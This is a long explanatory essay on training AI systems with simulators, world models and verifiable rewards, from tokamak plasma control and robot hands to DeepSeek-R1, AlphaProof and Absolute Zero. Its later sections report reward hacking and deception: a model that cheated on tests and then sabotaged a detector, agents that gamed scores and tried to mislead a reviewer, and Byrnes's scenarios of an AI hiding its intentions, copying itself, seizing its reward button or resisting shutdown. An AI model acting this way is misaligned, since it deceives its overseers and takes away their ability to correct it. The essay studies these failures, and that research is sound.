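The reward has to combine several targets into one number. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, used a simple version of the same approach on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. A part of the plasma that is Δ centimetres from its target scores

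x = 2 / (1 + 19^(Δ/8))

which is 1 for a perfect match, 0.37 at 4 cm and 0.1 at 8 cm. The total is an average of these scores, each weighted by e^(−5x), so the lowest score counts most. If the outline scores 0.9 and the position scores 0.1, the total is about 0.11, whereas a plain average would be 0.5. A controller therefore can't make up for a badly placed plasma with an excellent outline.

The controller could fail thousands of times in simulation without damaging anything, but the simulator was far slower than the real machine. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* that one second of plasma takes about five hours to simulate during training. Degrave and colleagues ran 5,000 copies of the simulator at once and usually finished training in one to three days.

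On the real machine, Degrave and colleagues considered it reasonable to aim for errors within 5 kiloamperes (kA) for the current and 2 cm for the outline. In the first demonstration, the typical errors were 0.62 kA and 0.75 cm. They then tried harder shapes:

| Plasma | Current error | Outline error |
|---|---|---|
| Tall and narrow, which makes it prone to drift up or down | 1.2 kA | 1.6 cm |
| Shape proposed for ITER, a much larger tokamak, with added heating | 2.6 kA | 1.4 cm |
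| "Negative triangularity", a D shape facing backwards | 3.5 kA | 1.3 cm |
| "Snowflake", which spreads the exhaust over several places on the wall | 0.50 kA | 0.65 cm |

Degrave and colleagues also kept two separate "droplets" of plasma in the vessel for 200 milliseconds. They think conventional methods could probably have done this too, but only after a lot of design work. With the network, they changed the starting conditions and wrote a new reward.

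This is strong evidence that a simulator can replace human demonstrations when the physics is well understood. The team still needed data on how plasma behaved in earlier experiments, which supplied the starting states and plausible ranges for the simulator's unknown parameters. But nobody had to show the network which voltages to choose.

People also supplied the goals. When Degrave and colleagues rewarded the network only for the plasma's position and current, it produced a rounder plasma, which is easier to keep stable. That was harmless in a laboratory, but in other settings people may care a great deal about what the reward doesn't specify.

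Later controllers often show small, persistent errors that come from the simulator. At DIII-D, a point near the bottom of the plasma, where the magnetic field lines cross, was typically off by 0.4 cm horizontally but 4 cm vertically. Subbotin and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to differences between simulated and real plasmas. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026) also reports a controller that followed its targets on the real machine but never quite settled on them. To reduce such errors, *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) used a simulator that included imperfect sensors and equipment limits. The controller then ran in more than ten real experiments.

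### Plasma behaviour learned from records

*High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a world model built from 832 past experiments on a Chinese tokamak. The model uses the previous 30 milliseconds of data to predict the plasma's current and shape, and the coil currents, one millisecond ahead. To predict further, it has to use its own predictions as input, so small errors compound, as they do in imitation learning. Wu and colleagues therefore replaced more and more of the recorded inputs with the model's own outputs during training. Like DAgger, this trains a system on the situations its own mistakes lead to.

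The world model was fast enough to train a controller in 22 minutes on one consumer graphics card. The controller then ran the real tokamak for 400 milliseconds. In another experiment, it reached a plasma shape that differed somewhat from the one used in training.

The most informative test for domains without precedent measured the model's predictions without a controller. Wu and colleagues trained the model on experiments with currents of 300 to 600 kA and tested it on experiments at 700 kA. In one example, its prediction of the current was off by 152.6 kA. If that was the error at the peak, the model predicted about 547 kA, which is within the training range. It predicted the plasma's shape much more accurately.

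Adding two or four experiments at 700 kA to the training data reduced the error by 90%, and with six the model did almost as well as with all 67. This is encouraging for domains where people can try something new a few times at little risk. But the error was largest when the model had no data at 700 kA, and collecting that data required running the machine at that current.

### Varying the simulator

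Engineers rarely know the exact values a simulator needs for quantities such as friction and weight. In *domain randomisation*, they train a system on many versions of the simulator with different values, in the hope that the real ones fall within the range. Degrave and colleagues used it for the plasma properties they couldn't measure directly.

The best-known example is a robot hand that OpenAI trained in simulation to solve a Rubik's cube. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, so the hand only had to turn them without dropping the cube. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, estimate that training used about 13,000 years of simulated experience. They also automated the choice of ranges:

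1. Training starts with one simulated hand, based on measurements of the real one.
2. The program sets one property to the edge of its current range, picks the others at random and tests the controller.
3. If the controller does well on average, the program widens that range. If it does badly, the program narrows it.
4. The controller keeps practising on hands drawn from the current ranges, which usually become more varied as it improves.

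Akkaya and colleagues compared methods on an easier task, in which the hand turned a block to a series of target positions. The score is the average number of successes in a row, up to 50:

| How the team set the ranges | Simulated hand | Real hand |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatically, with the same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatically, with the widest ranges | 46.7 | 32.0 |

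Of the first two controllers, the one with the higher simulated score did about a fifth as well as the other in reality. Each real score comes from only ten trials, and the controller with the widest ranges also trained for longer and on more computers. Even so, the gap between 42.5 and 2.7 shows that a good simulated score can be a poor guide to real performance.

The hand's vision system had the same problem. When trained without randomisation, it misjudged the cube's orientation by about 4° in simulated images and 129° in real ones. Training with randomisation changed these errors to 6.5° and 7.8°.

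Randomising a simulator's parameters can correct for a wrong value more easily than for a physical effect the simulator leaves out. Training with a range of friction values prepares a robot for slippery objects, but not for sticky ones if the simulator doesn't model stickiness. Akkaya and colleagues tried to account for missing effects by using random neural networks to disturb the simulation. These disturbances can make a controller more robust, but they may not resemble the effects the engineers left out.

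The ranges are also less likely to include all the true values as the number of unknowns grows. Suppose a simulator has 20 uncertain numbers, and the range for each has an independent 95% chance of containing the true value. The chance that all 20 do is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A controller may still cope if a few true values fall slightly outside their ranges, but nobody can tell from the simulator whether it will.

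The DIII-D experiments are a more recent example. Subbotin and colleagues varied the starting temperature of the simulated plasma, but in their first method the plasma always cooled during a run because the simulator included no extra heating. On the real machine, controllers trained this way made larger errors as heating beams raised the pressure. In their second method, they kept the pressure steady within each run and varied it between runs. The new controllers did about equally well at every pressure they tested.

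Subbotin and colleagues suggest treating the randomised range as the limit of normal operation. If a future power plant left that range, its safety systems would take over. This is sensible for a plant that can shut down safely, but a Martian settlement can't shut down its air supply whenever conditions leave the range its designers simulated.

### Driving scenes nobody recorded

Self-driving cars also have to handle events that are too rare or dangerous to practise on the road. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a system that can simulate such events by generating artificial data from cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The simulated events can include a tornado, a flooded street, a truck facing the wrong way or an elephant in the road.

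Waymo started with Genie 3, a Google DeepMind world model that had learned from a huge and varied collection of videos. It then trained the model further to produce lidar data in the form its cars use. Engineers can control a scene in three ways:

- They can change what the car does, for example to see whether it could have safely kept going at a point where it gave way.
- They can rearrange the roads, traffic lights and other vehicles.
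- They can describe a scene in words, including the weather and time of day.

When a simulator only reconstructs a recorded drive, its images break down if the car strays too far from the original route, because the cameras never recorded what was there. Waymo's model fills in the missing parts. According to Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026), the company expects the model to help it expand into more markets.

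Waymo's announcement includes many videos but no measurements of how closely the generated events match real ones, or of whether practising on them makes the cars safer. Waymo says its cars have driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver, but mileage alone doesn't show how accurate the generated scenes are.

A simulated scene can look convincing and still be wrong. Starling Lab (2026) describes using Genie 3 to turn a 1930s photograph of migrant workers into a scene viewers could move through. Genie 3 invented everything beyond the edges of the photograph, but the invented parts looked like further documentation of the same place. In a simulation for driverless cars, realistic elephant skin matters less than whether the elephant charges, freezes or runs as a real one would when the car brakes. Videos of elephants provide some evidence of how they react, but probably few show one meeting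 a driverless taxi.

Developers could test such a model by leaving every recording of one type of event, such as heavy snow, out of its training data, then comparing the snow it generates with real snow. This would resemble Wu and colleagues' test at 700 kA. The test would be hard to run on Genie 3, since any large collection of videos probably contains snow. Even a good result would not show that the model does as well on events nobody has filmed.

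### How optimisers exploit a simulator's errors

Engineers check a simulator by comparing its predictions with real events, but the newer the conditions, the fewer real events there are to compare. Optimisation makes this lack of data more dangerous because it favours plans that perform better in the simulator than they would in reality.

Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good in reality, and the simulator misjudges each by a random amount with a standard deviation of one point. The plan with the highest simulated score will look about 3.2 points better than it is. With a million plans, it will look about 4.9 points better, so the larger search finds a larger error but no better plan. Real simulators can be worse, because many of their errors are the same on every run and an optimiser can find a strategy that relies on one of them.

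Tracey and colleagues foresaw a case of this when they split long plasma experiments into shorter pieces to speed up training. Each piece began with fresh coil currents, so a controller could have learned to drive the coils too hard near the end of a piece, because the piece would end before the consequences appeared. They recommend running the full experiment in a quarter to a half of the simulator's copies, and they didn't see the problem in practice.

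Engineers who know about a flaw can penalise the system for approaching the conditions where it occurs. TCV's power supplies can get stuck when the current in a coil changes direction, so Degrave and colleagues discouraged currents near zero. The network learned to raise the voltage when it had to reverse a current, which avoided the fault. The researchers also ended simulated runs that entered conditions where they knew the simulator was unreliable.

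Unknown flaws are harder to deal with. One approach is to train several world models separately, called an *ensemble*, and treat disagreement among them as a warning. Suppose five models predict scores of 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 for one plan, and 2, 5, 15, 18 and 20 for another. The second plan has the higher average, 12 against 10, but a cautious system that judges each plan by its lowest prediction would choose the first.

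Disagreement between models can reveal errors only if the models disagree where they are wrong. Wu and colleagues combined five models, but the ensemble still missed the current at 700 kA. All five had learned from the same records, so they could be wrong in the same places. A single model's estimate of its own uncertainty can also fail. Rudner and colleagues found this in models trained by imitation, which became overconfident away from their training data.

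Real trials can reveal gaps in the models, and engineers can limit the danger by running the trials in stages. At DIII-D, Subbotin and colleagues let their controller take over near the end of experiments that other scientists were running. In its first test, a separate fast stabiliser helped hold the plasma in place. They then extended the controller's run from 0.5 to 3 seconds and switched off the stabiliser partway through. After each stage, engineers can use the new data to correct the simulator before the next.

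Even then, Degrave and colleagues don't guarantee that their controllers will avoid disruptions, in which the plasma suddenly collapses. They recommend a separate protection system for any tokamak that such a collapse could damage.

Proceeding in stages helps most when problems appear gradually and early enough to be stopped. It helps much less with a drug whose harm appears after thirty years. A small test of reflective particles could show how they spread through the upper atmosphere, but might reveal little about how rainfall would change if a government used them on the whole planet.

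### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, co-author of *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, thinks that developers shouldn't rely on simulated experience at all. In the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and his former student Khurram Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". They base this on their "big world hypothesis": the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. Every model of it is therefore an approximation that needs continual updating, so a system should keep learning from the world itself.

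Results from OpenAI's robot hand give this some support. An earlier controller had averaged 18.8 successes in a row on the real hand, but it averaged 4.0 when Akkaya and colleagues ran it again, presumably because both the hand and the simulator had changed since. There were few trials, but a controller that kept learning might have adjusted to the new hardware.

The plasma experiments, however, show that a fixed approximation can be good enough for a narrow task, since TCV's controllers worked without any learning on the real machine. Engineers often need to simulate only a small part of the world, which may be too complex to simulate as a whole.

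The main problem with Sutton's proposal is that mistakes in case (b) can do irreversible harm. A system that learned to run a settlement's air supply by trial and error could suffocate the residents. It therefore has to be fairly good at the task before it makes its first real decision, and where nobody has made such decisions before, a simulator may be the only place to practise.

Sutton's argument is more convincing as a warning against trusting a simulator indefinitely. Developers can use a simulator to make the first real attempt less dangerous, then correct the simulator with whatever they can safely observe. But they depend on it most at the start, when they have the least evidence that it is right.

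### Simulating people

A simulation of a Martian airlock can rely on the laws of physics, which are the same on Mars as on Earth, but no comparable equation predicts how a settlement's town council will behave. To simulate the settlement's politics, developers would have to base the simulated settlers on what people have done, said or written, for example by having a language model play each one. The simulation could then generate millions of new council meetings, but the settlers' behavior would still be based on the human record, which contains no precedent for a Martian settlement.

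Such a simulation could still help with the causal gap. If a voting rule leads to deadlock among simulated settlers, it may do the same among real ones, and the designers can look for the reason. The simulation is much weaker evidence about the value gap. A simulated settler who approves of the town's charter answers based on what people on Earth have written, whereas the real settlers' values may change after decades on Mars. An optimiser searching for the charter that simulated settlers like best may also find one they like mainly because of quirks in the language model.

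Developers could vary the settlers' temperaments, much as OpenAI varied the properties of its simulated hand. A charter that works for many kinds of settler is probably safer than one that works for a single kind. But they would have to base the range of temperaments on people who have lived on Earth, and they couldn't check whether it included the people who will grow up on Mars.

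## Experiments with learning from outcomes alone

Simulated settlers can only behave as people on Earth have behaved, and even a simulator based on physics contains errors that an optimiser can exploit. Developers can avoid both problems by training a system on the real results of its actions. They then need no demonstrations or expert guesses about which actions are good, but they do need a result they can measure. Most experiments therefore come from mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check an answer within seconds.

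### Why Silver and Sutton want outcome rewards

Silver and Sutton argue that having people judge a system's actions before seeing the results usually limits what the system can learn. If an expert gives a good strategy a low score, training makes the system less likely to use it. For example, a professional who judged AlphaGo's 37th move by conventional Go teaching would have given it a low score.

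This ceiling is higher than the one imitation imposes, because people can often recognise good work that they couldn't have produced. But recognising good work usually takes some experience of similar work, which people lack in a domain without precedent.

Silver and Sutton also worry about mistakes in the human record. A system trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained the physical world through spirits, and one trained on the thinking of 1,000 years ago might have explained it through God. People corrected these explanations by running experiments, and more writing from the same period would not have helped. Silver and Sutton therefore want AI systems to act in the world for months or years and learn from what happens. The reward might be based on carbon dioxide levels for a system meant to slow global warming, or on exam results for a language tutor.

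Silver has since founded Ineffable Intelligence to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*.

Someone still has to choose which outcomes count, and Silver and Sutton suggest doing this on two levels. On the lower level, the system tries to increase a reward that combines several measurements. On the upper level, the user reports how satisfied she is, and a second learning process adjusts the combination to make her more satisfied.

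Suppose a fitness assistant scores each plan from 0 to 1 on steps walked and on sleep. A hard plan scores 1.0 for steps and 0.2 for sleep, and a gentle plan scores 0.6 and 0.7. With weights of 0.8 for steps and 0.2 for sleep, the hard plan wins 0.84 to 0.62. The user tries it and complains that she is exhausted. The upper level then makes the weights equal, and the gentle plan wins 0.65 to 0.60.

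Her complaint is human feedback, but she gives it after experiencing the result, so it is better evidence about the value gap than a guess beforehand would be. She also has to live through the bad plan first, which is acceptable for a tiring week but not for a drug that does permanent damage.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that learning from experience will increase some risks. People have fewer chances to step in when a system acts by itself for long periods, and they may find it harder to understand a system that has moved away from human ways of thinking. But they also expect three safety benefits:

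- A system that keeps learning can adapt when hardware breaks or a pandemic changes society. It might also notice that its behaviour is distressing people, and change it.
- People can correct a badly chosen reward bit by bit. If a system told to make paperclips starts making too many, they can change its reward long before it uses up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton add that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.
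- Real experiments take time. A new drug needs trials however cleverly an AI designed it, which may limit how fast AI can improve itself.

The first two benefits are weakest in case (b) because they depend on problems showing up early enough for someone to react, while the third is weakest in case (a). Much of AI research consists of writing and testing software, where results often arrive quickly.

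### How a verifier trains a language model

A *verifier* is a procedure, such as a proof checker or a test suite, that marks an answer right or wrong without a human judge. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a common way to train a language model with one:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem.
2. The verifier gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.
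3. The training program compares each reward with the others in the group.
4. It adjusts the model to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

Step 3 uses this formula:

advantage = (reward − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. If only one attempt were correct, its advantage would be about +2.65, so a rare success has a larger effect on the model than a common one.

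If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds occasionally. If a proof takes ten steps, and a random guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right at each step, only one attempt in 10^30 would succeed. No computer could make that many attempts. Human data can give the model a much better starting point.

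The verifier usually checks only the final answer, so a model that gets it right through faulty reasoning receives as much credit as one that reasons well. However, faulty reasoning will presumably fail more often on other problems.

### How much human data remained

DeepSeek used this method to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It started with a model that had learned to predict human text and skipped the usual stage of training on worked examples. The training problems came from mathematics, programming and logic, and had known answers or test cases. At each of 10,400 steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts.

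On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. Both figures are well above the average human competitor's. The model also began to write much longer solutions, in which it checked its own work and tried other approaches, although nobody had shown it how.

During training, DeepSeek used the KL divergence discussed earlier to penalise the model for departing from a reference model. Every 400 steps, DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest version of the model. The penalty therefore kept the model fairly close to its recent versions, but the model could still move a long way from its starting point over the whole run.

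DeepSeek brought back human judgements when it turned this model into a product. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and general questions. To train the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added thousands of examples of readable reasoning and two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 comparisons made by another AI, DeepSeek-V3. These comparisons therefore reflected human preferences only indirectly, if at all.

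The company had avoided reward models for reasoning problems because it found them vulnerable to *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well in ways the designers did not intend. In the final stage of R1's training, it used preference-based rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, since longer use could lead to hacking. A verifier for mathematics is harder to exploit, but it can't be used to judge the quality of an essay.

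AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program, writes proofs in a formal language, so a computer can check every step. Silver and Sutton say it started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated another 100 million by trial and error. In 2024, AlphaProof and a geometry program together scored at silver-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. A year later, a general language model from Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level with proofs in ordinary language.

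The human proofs make up only about 0.1% of AlphaProof's total, but they are more important than that share suggests, because a program that started with random guesses might never have found enough valid proofs to learn from. People also wrote many of the problems AlphaProof practised on.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, went further and let a language model invent its own problems. Each problem concerns a program, an input and an output. For example, a program that reverses words turns "Mars" into "sraM". The model might have to predict the output from the program and the input, find an input that produces a given output, or write the program from examples of inputs and outputs. The computer runs the code to check that the problem makes sense and that the answer is right.

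The same model sets the problems and solves them. For setting a problem, it gets a reward of

1 − (share of attempts that succeed)

but it gets 0 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. A problem solved in two attempts out of eight earns 0.75, and one solved in seven out of eight earns 0.125. Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring problems of moderate difficulty, though the formula in fact gives the most to problems that the model can only just solve. As the model improves, its old problems earn less, so it has to invent harder ones.

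Two versions with about seven billion parameters (adjustable numbers) improved their average scores in mathematics by 10.9 and 15.2 points, although they had been trained only on programming puzzles. Averaged over mathematics and programming, the method also scored 1.8 points higher than earlier models trained on human-written problems with verified answers. Larger models gained more.

When Zhao and colleagues applied the method to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the model occasionally produced reasoning that they found concerning, which they called an "uh-oh moment". A verifier that checks only whether code gives the right output would not penalize such reasoning.

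The "zero data" in the paper's title refers to the problems and answers used in this final stage of training. All three systems still depended on people:

| System | What people supplied | What the system generated |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | The text it first learned from, and problems with answers or tests | Its reasoning and solutions |
| AlphaProof | About 100,000 formal proofs, and many of the problems | About 100 million further proofs |
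| Absolute Zero | The text and code it first learned from, the programming language, and the three types of puzzle | The puzzles and their solutions |

AlphaGo Zero needed none of this except the rules, but it learned only Go.

### New abilities, or better use of old ones

Training the model on programming puzzles improved its mathematics by a somewhat surprising amount. One explanation is that the model had already learned a lot of mathematics from human writing and became better at using it. If this is typical, training with a verifier may take models less far beyond the human record than it seems to.

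Yang Yue, Zhiqi Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Several of them also worked on Absolute Zero. They compared models before and after training with a verifier, and gave each model many attempts at every problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

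1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose the original model solves each of two problems in 2% of attempts. After training, it solves one of them in 80% of attempts and never solves the other. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 40% and the original 2%. With 256 attempts per problem, the original has a 99.4% chance of solving each one, while the trained model can still solve only one.

Yue and colleagues found that, in several groups of models, the trained models did better than the originals when given only a few attempts, but the originals caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. The researchers concluded that training had mostly made the models more likely to use solutions they could already find, and had sometimes made them less likely to find others.

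Two replies appeared within months. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues argued that earlier experiments had stopped training too soon. They trained a model for much longer on more varied tasks, and it solved some problems that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it was given. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Xumeng Wen and colleagues objected to the measure, because a model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer by luck or through bad reasoning. When they also required the reasoning to be correct, the trained models kept their lead over the originals.

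I think these results are compatible. Reinforcement learning can create new abilities, since AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and became stronger than any human player. But a short training run may just teach a language model to use the abilities it already has, because that is the easiest way to earn more reward.

The distinction also matters less in practice than it might seem. Finding a solution once in 256 attempts is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt succeeded. Without a verifier, a model that is right 80% of the time is much more useful than one that is right 2% of the time, even if both have the same abilities in principle. But if a new domain requires an idea that the original model never produces, the same training will have no successes to reward, however long it continues.

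### Byrnes's objection

So far the verifiers have worked well, because a correct answer was what the developers wanted. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes argues that this won't be true of powerful systems trained on outcomes in the real world. He agrees with Silver and Sutton that such systems are coming, but thinks their plan for controlling the systems would fail.

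He first objects that every reward they mention can be gamed. If an assistant's reward depends on a user's step count, the assistant could increase its reward by attaching her activity tracker to a paint shaker. It could also force her to exercise and stop her from switching the assistant off. Adding her reported satisfaction to the reward would give the assistant a reason to pressure her into saying she is satisfied.

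Letting the user adjust the reward doesn't solve this. If the assistant in the fitness example could tamper with the tracker to record perfect scores for both steps and sleep, tampering would score 1.0 whatever weights the user chose, and would beat every honest plan. Byrnes calls a hypothetical system that chooses among combinations of a hundred measurements "a 100-dimensional snake pit", because he expects every combination to lead to dangerous behaviour.

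Byrnes's second complaint is about correction by trial and error. Developers now train a system, see what it does, and change the reward if they don't like the result. He mentions a program that was supposed to race a boat in a video game but went in circles collecting points while the boat was on fire. The developers could see the problem and try a different reward.

Byrnes expects this to keep working for quite a while, until a system can plan well enough to treat its developers' corrections as another obstacle. Such a system might behave well while people are watching and meanwhile copy itself to other computers, so its developers would see nothing to correct until it was too late. Earlier warning signs might not help much, because developers would probably train away the visible behaviour and think they had solved the problem.

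Byrnes also gives a reason to value human data that is unrelated to skill. A language model first learns to continue human writing, so it picks up human habits of conduct along with human knowledge. He thinks people can therefore take a present-day chatbot's friendliness more or less at face value, with some caveats. A system whose behaviour came almost entirely from outcome rewards would lack this source of decency and would learn to be kind only where kindness was rewarded.

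This part of Byrnes's argument depends on how future systems are built. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Absolute Zero both started from models trained on human writing, so his worry only partly applies to them. It applies much more to the systems Silver and Sutton describe, which would learn mostly from their own experience.

### Can developers correct problems as they appear?

Silver and Sutton compare correcting a reward to how people manage one another. A manager who sees staff gaming a sales target changes the target, and rarely needs to foresee every trick. If AI systems improve gradually, developers could similarly learn from many small failures before a large one was possible. One of Byrnes's commenters attributed this view to Silver, suggesting that he sees alignment as a normal engineering problem.

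Another commenter made a stronger case for optimism, arguing that a system that games its reward is often useless as well as dangerous. Suppose a company uses a million AI systems to do AI research, and they learn to write papers that look good but describe methods that don't work. The company's progress would stall until it found a lasting solution to reward hacking. If so, anyone who wants very capable systems will have to solve a large part of the alignment problem first.

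Byrnes replied that companies could get useful work without solving it. They could reward an AI only when someone presses a button, and wait to press it until they are sure the work succeeded. An AI told to earn a billion dollars would get nothing until the money was in the bank and the owner had checked how it got there. This would be profitable in the short term, until the AI became able to seize the button, but it would not make the AI care about anyone.

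The button is a good answer for tasks whose success is easy to see. Byrnes conceded that it wouldn't work for research on alignment itself, because people can believe a wrong argument about alignment for years. The commenter was more hopeful, arguing that checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. At the end of the exchange, they still disagreed about how often checking is much easier.

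A third participant pointed out that the danger depends on when reward hacking becomes unmanageable. If that happens before AI can automate AI research, companies will have to deal with the problem to make progress. If it happens only after AI has done useful alignment research, people may have better tools. The dangerous case is in between, when AI can speed up its own development but can't yet be trusted to work on alignment.

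Success in correcting today's systems can't settle this dispute, because Byrnes also predicts it. It's more useful to ask whether reward hacking leads to deception and whether developers would notice.

### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025 by Monte MacDiarmid, Benjamin Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, examined the link with deception. The researchers gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training programme, which they had picked because they could be cheated on. One trick was to make a program exit early with a signal that meant "all tests passed".

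The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same time, it began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with imaginary criminals and reasoned about hiding its goals. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of runs.

After ordinary human-feedback training, the model behaved well in conversations like those used in the training, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted more independently. This is close to what Byrnes fears, since a developer who checked only the conversations would have thought the model was safe.

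A much simpler remedy worked better, which was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. It still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The researchers' explanation is that human writing associates cheating with other kinds of wrongdoing, so a model that cheats may come to act like a generally dishonest character, but only if it is cheating against instructions.

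If this explanation is right, it complicates Byrnes's claim that human data makes models kinder. Human writing teaches a model both decent and villainous behaviour, and reward hacking can make the model more likely to act like a villain.

The experiment shows that training on outcomes can produce a deceptive model, but it doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers supplied the cheating methods and chose vulnerable tasks. They also discovered the problem and found a remedy, which supports Silver and Sutton. But the model hid its intentions poorly, and Byrnes's argument is about models that hide them well.

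### Automated researchers and their scores

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents did alignment research by trying to improve a score. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in other language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). They proposed a method, trained a model with it for about half an hour, and received a score from a separate program, repeating this process for up to 48 hours.

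For each test, the score measured how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improved from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap to 1.0. The researchers combined results from three to five tests using a geometric mean, which lowers the score when results are uneven. If a method closed 90% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third, its plain average would be 63%, but its geometric mean would be 43%. A method that made no progress on even one test scored zero overall.

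This made the score harder to game, and the results carried over fairly well. For all ten kinds of behaviour, the leading method also improved the agents' scores on a test they had never seen. When agents optimised a single test, the improvement didn't carry over. Developers who must rely on measured outcomes should therefore probably use several measures that are hard to satisfy with the same trick.

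The agents still cheated sometimes. A monitoring program flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, and the researchers excluded them. There were three kinds of cheating, and some cases involved more than one:

- In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. One agent's reasoning called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".
- In 10 cases, an agent made training data that copied the format of a test.
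- In 8 cases, an agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals.

The first kind can distort results, though it is hardly sinister, because the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high, as with the best of many simulated plans. Only one flagged method reached the top three for its kind of behaviour, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. Chen and colleagues did not report any of the flagged methods as results.

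The 2.4% rate counts only the cheating that the monitor caught. The program that confirmed each case was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared some of the agents' blind spots. Chen and colleagues point out that the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and that a more reward-seeking agent might try harder. The agents also weren't being trained on these scores, so the experiment shows how a present-day model behaves when given a score to improve, but not how years of such training would change it.

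In an early test, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent created training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The agent closed 65% of the gap in an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. This gives some support to the hope that AI will help with alignment before it becomes too dangerous to use. But the agent was optimising its score on that audit. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to check, and that agents have nothing to optimise when a new kind of failure has no test yet.

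The monitor found cheating partly by reading the agents' reasoning, which people may not always be able to follow. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning, which mixed English and Chinese, was a mild example. DeepSeek corrected this in the released model by rewarding the use of a single language, which slightly reduced performance. In September 2026, OpenAI found that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. This fits Silver and Sutton's warning about systems that move away from human ways of thinking, although the finding alone doesn't show that outcome rewards caused the change.

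### Rewarding only plans that people can follow

Developers would depend less on monitoring if a system had no reason to make long, deceptive plans in the first place. Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to achieve this in *MONA* (2025). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system gets credit at each step for all the rewards that follow, with later ones usually counting for less:

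r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. A harmless-looking first step therefore becomes more likely if it makes cheating possible later. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgement of the step itself:

r₁ + approval

The overseer approves a step if she expects it to be useful in the long run. The system can still work on long projects, but it gains nothing from setting up a trick that she doesn't foresee.

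One experiment with MONA used a language model that wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. As a hypothetical example, suppose the model's programs pass thorough tests 60% of the time and weak tests every time. Ordinary training would give weak tests a value of 1.0 and thorough ones 0.6, so the model would learn to write weak tests. Under MONA, success in the second step doesn't affect the reward for the first. If the overseer rates thorough tests at 0.8 and weak ones at 0.2, the model learns to write thorough tests.

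In another experiment, a simulated robot was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera was meant to stop it after that. Ordinary training taught the robot to block the camera with one box and then push in others for extra reward. With MONA, it pushed in one box as intended. In the third experiment, on reviewing loan applications, ordinary training also led to a trick involving several steps, while MONA did not. The overseer did not have to detect the trick in any of the three experiments.

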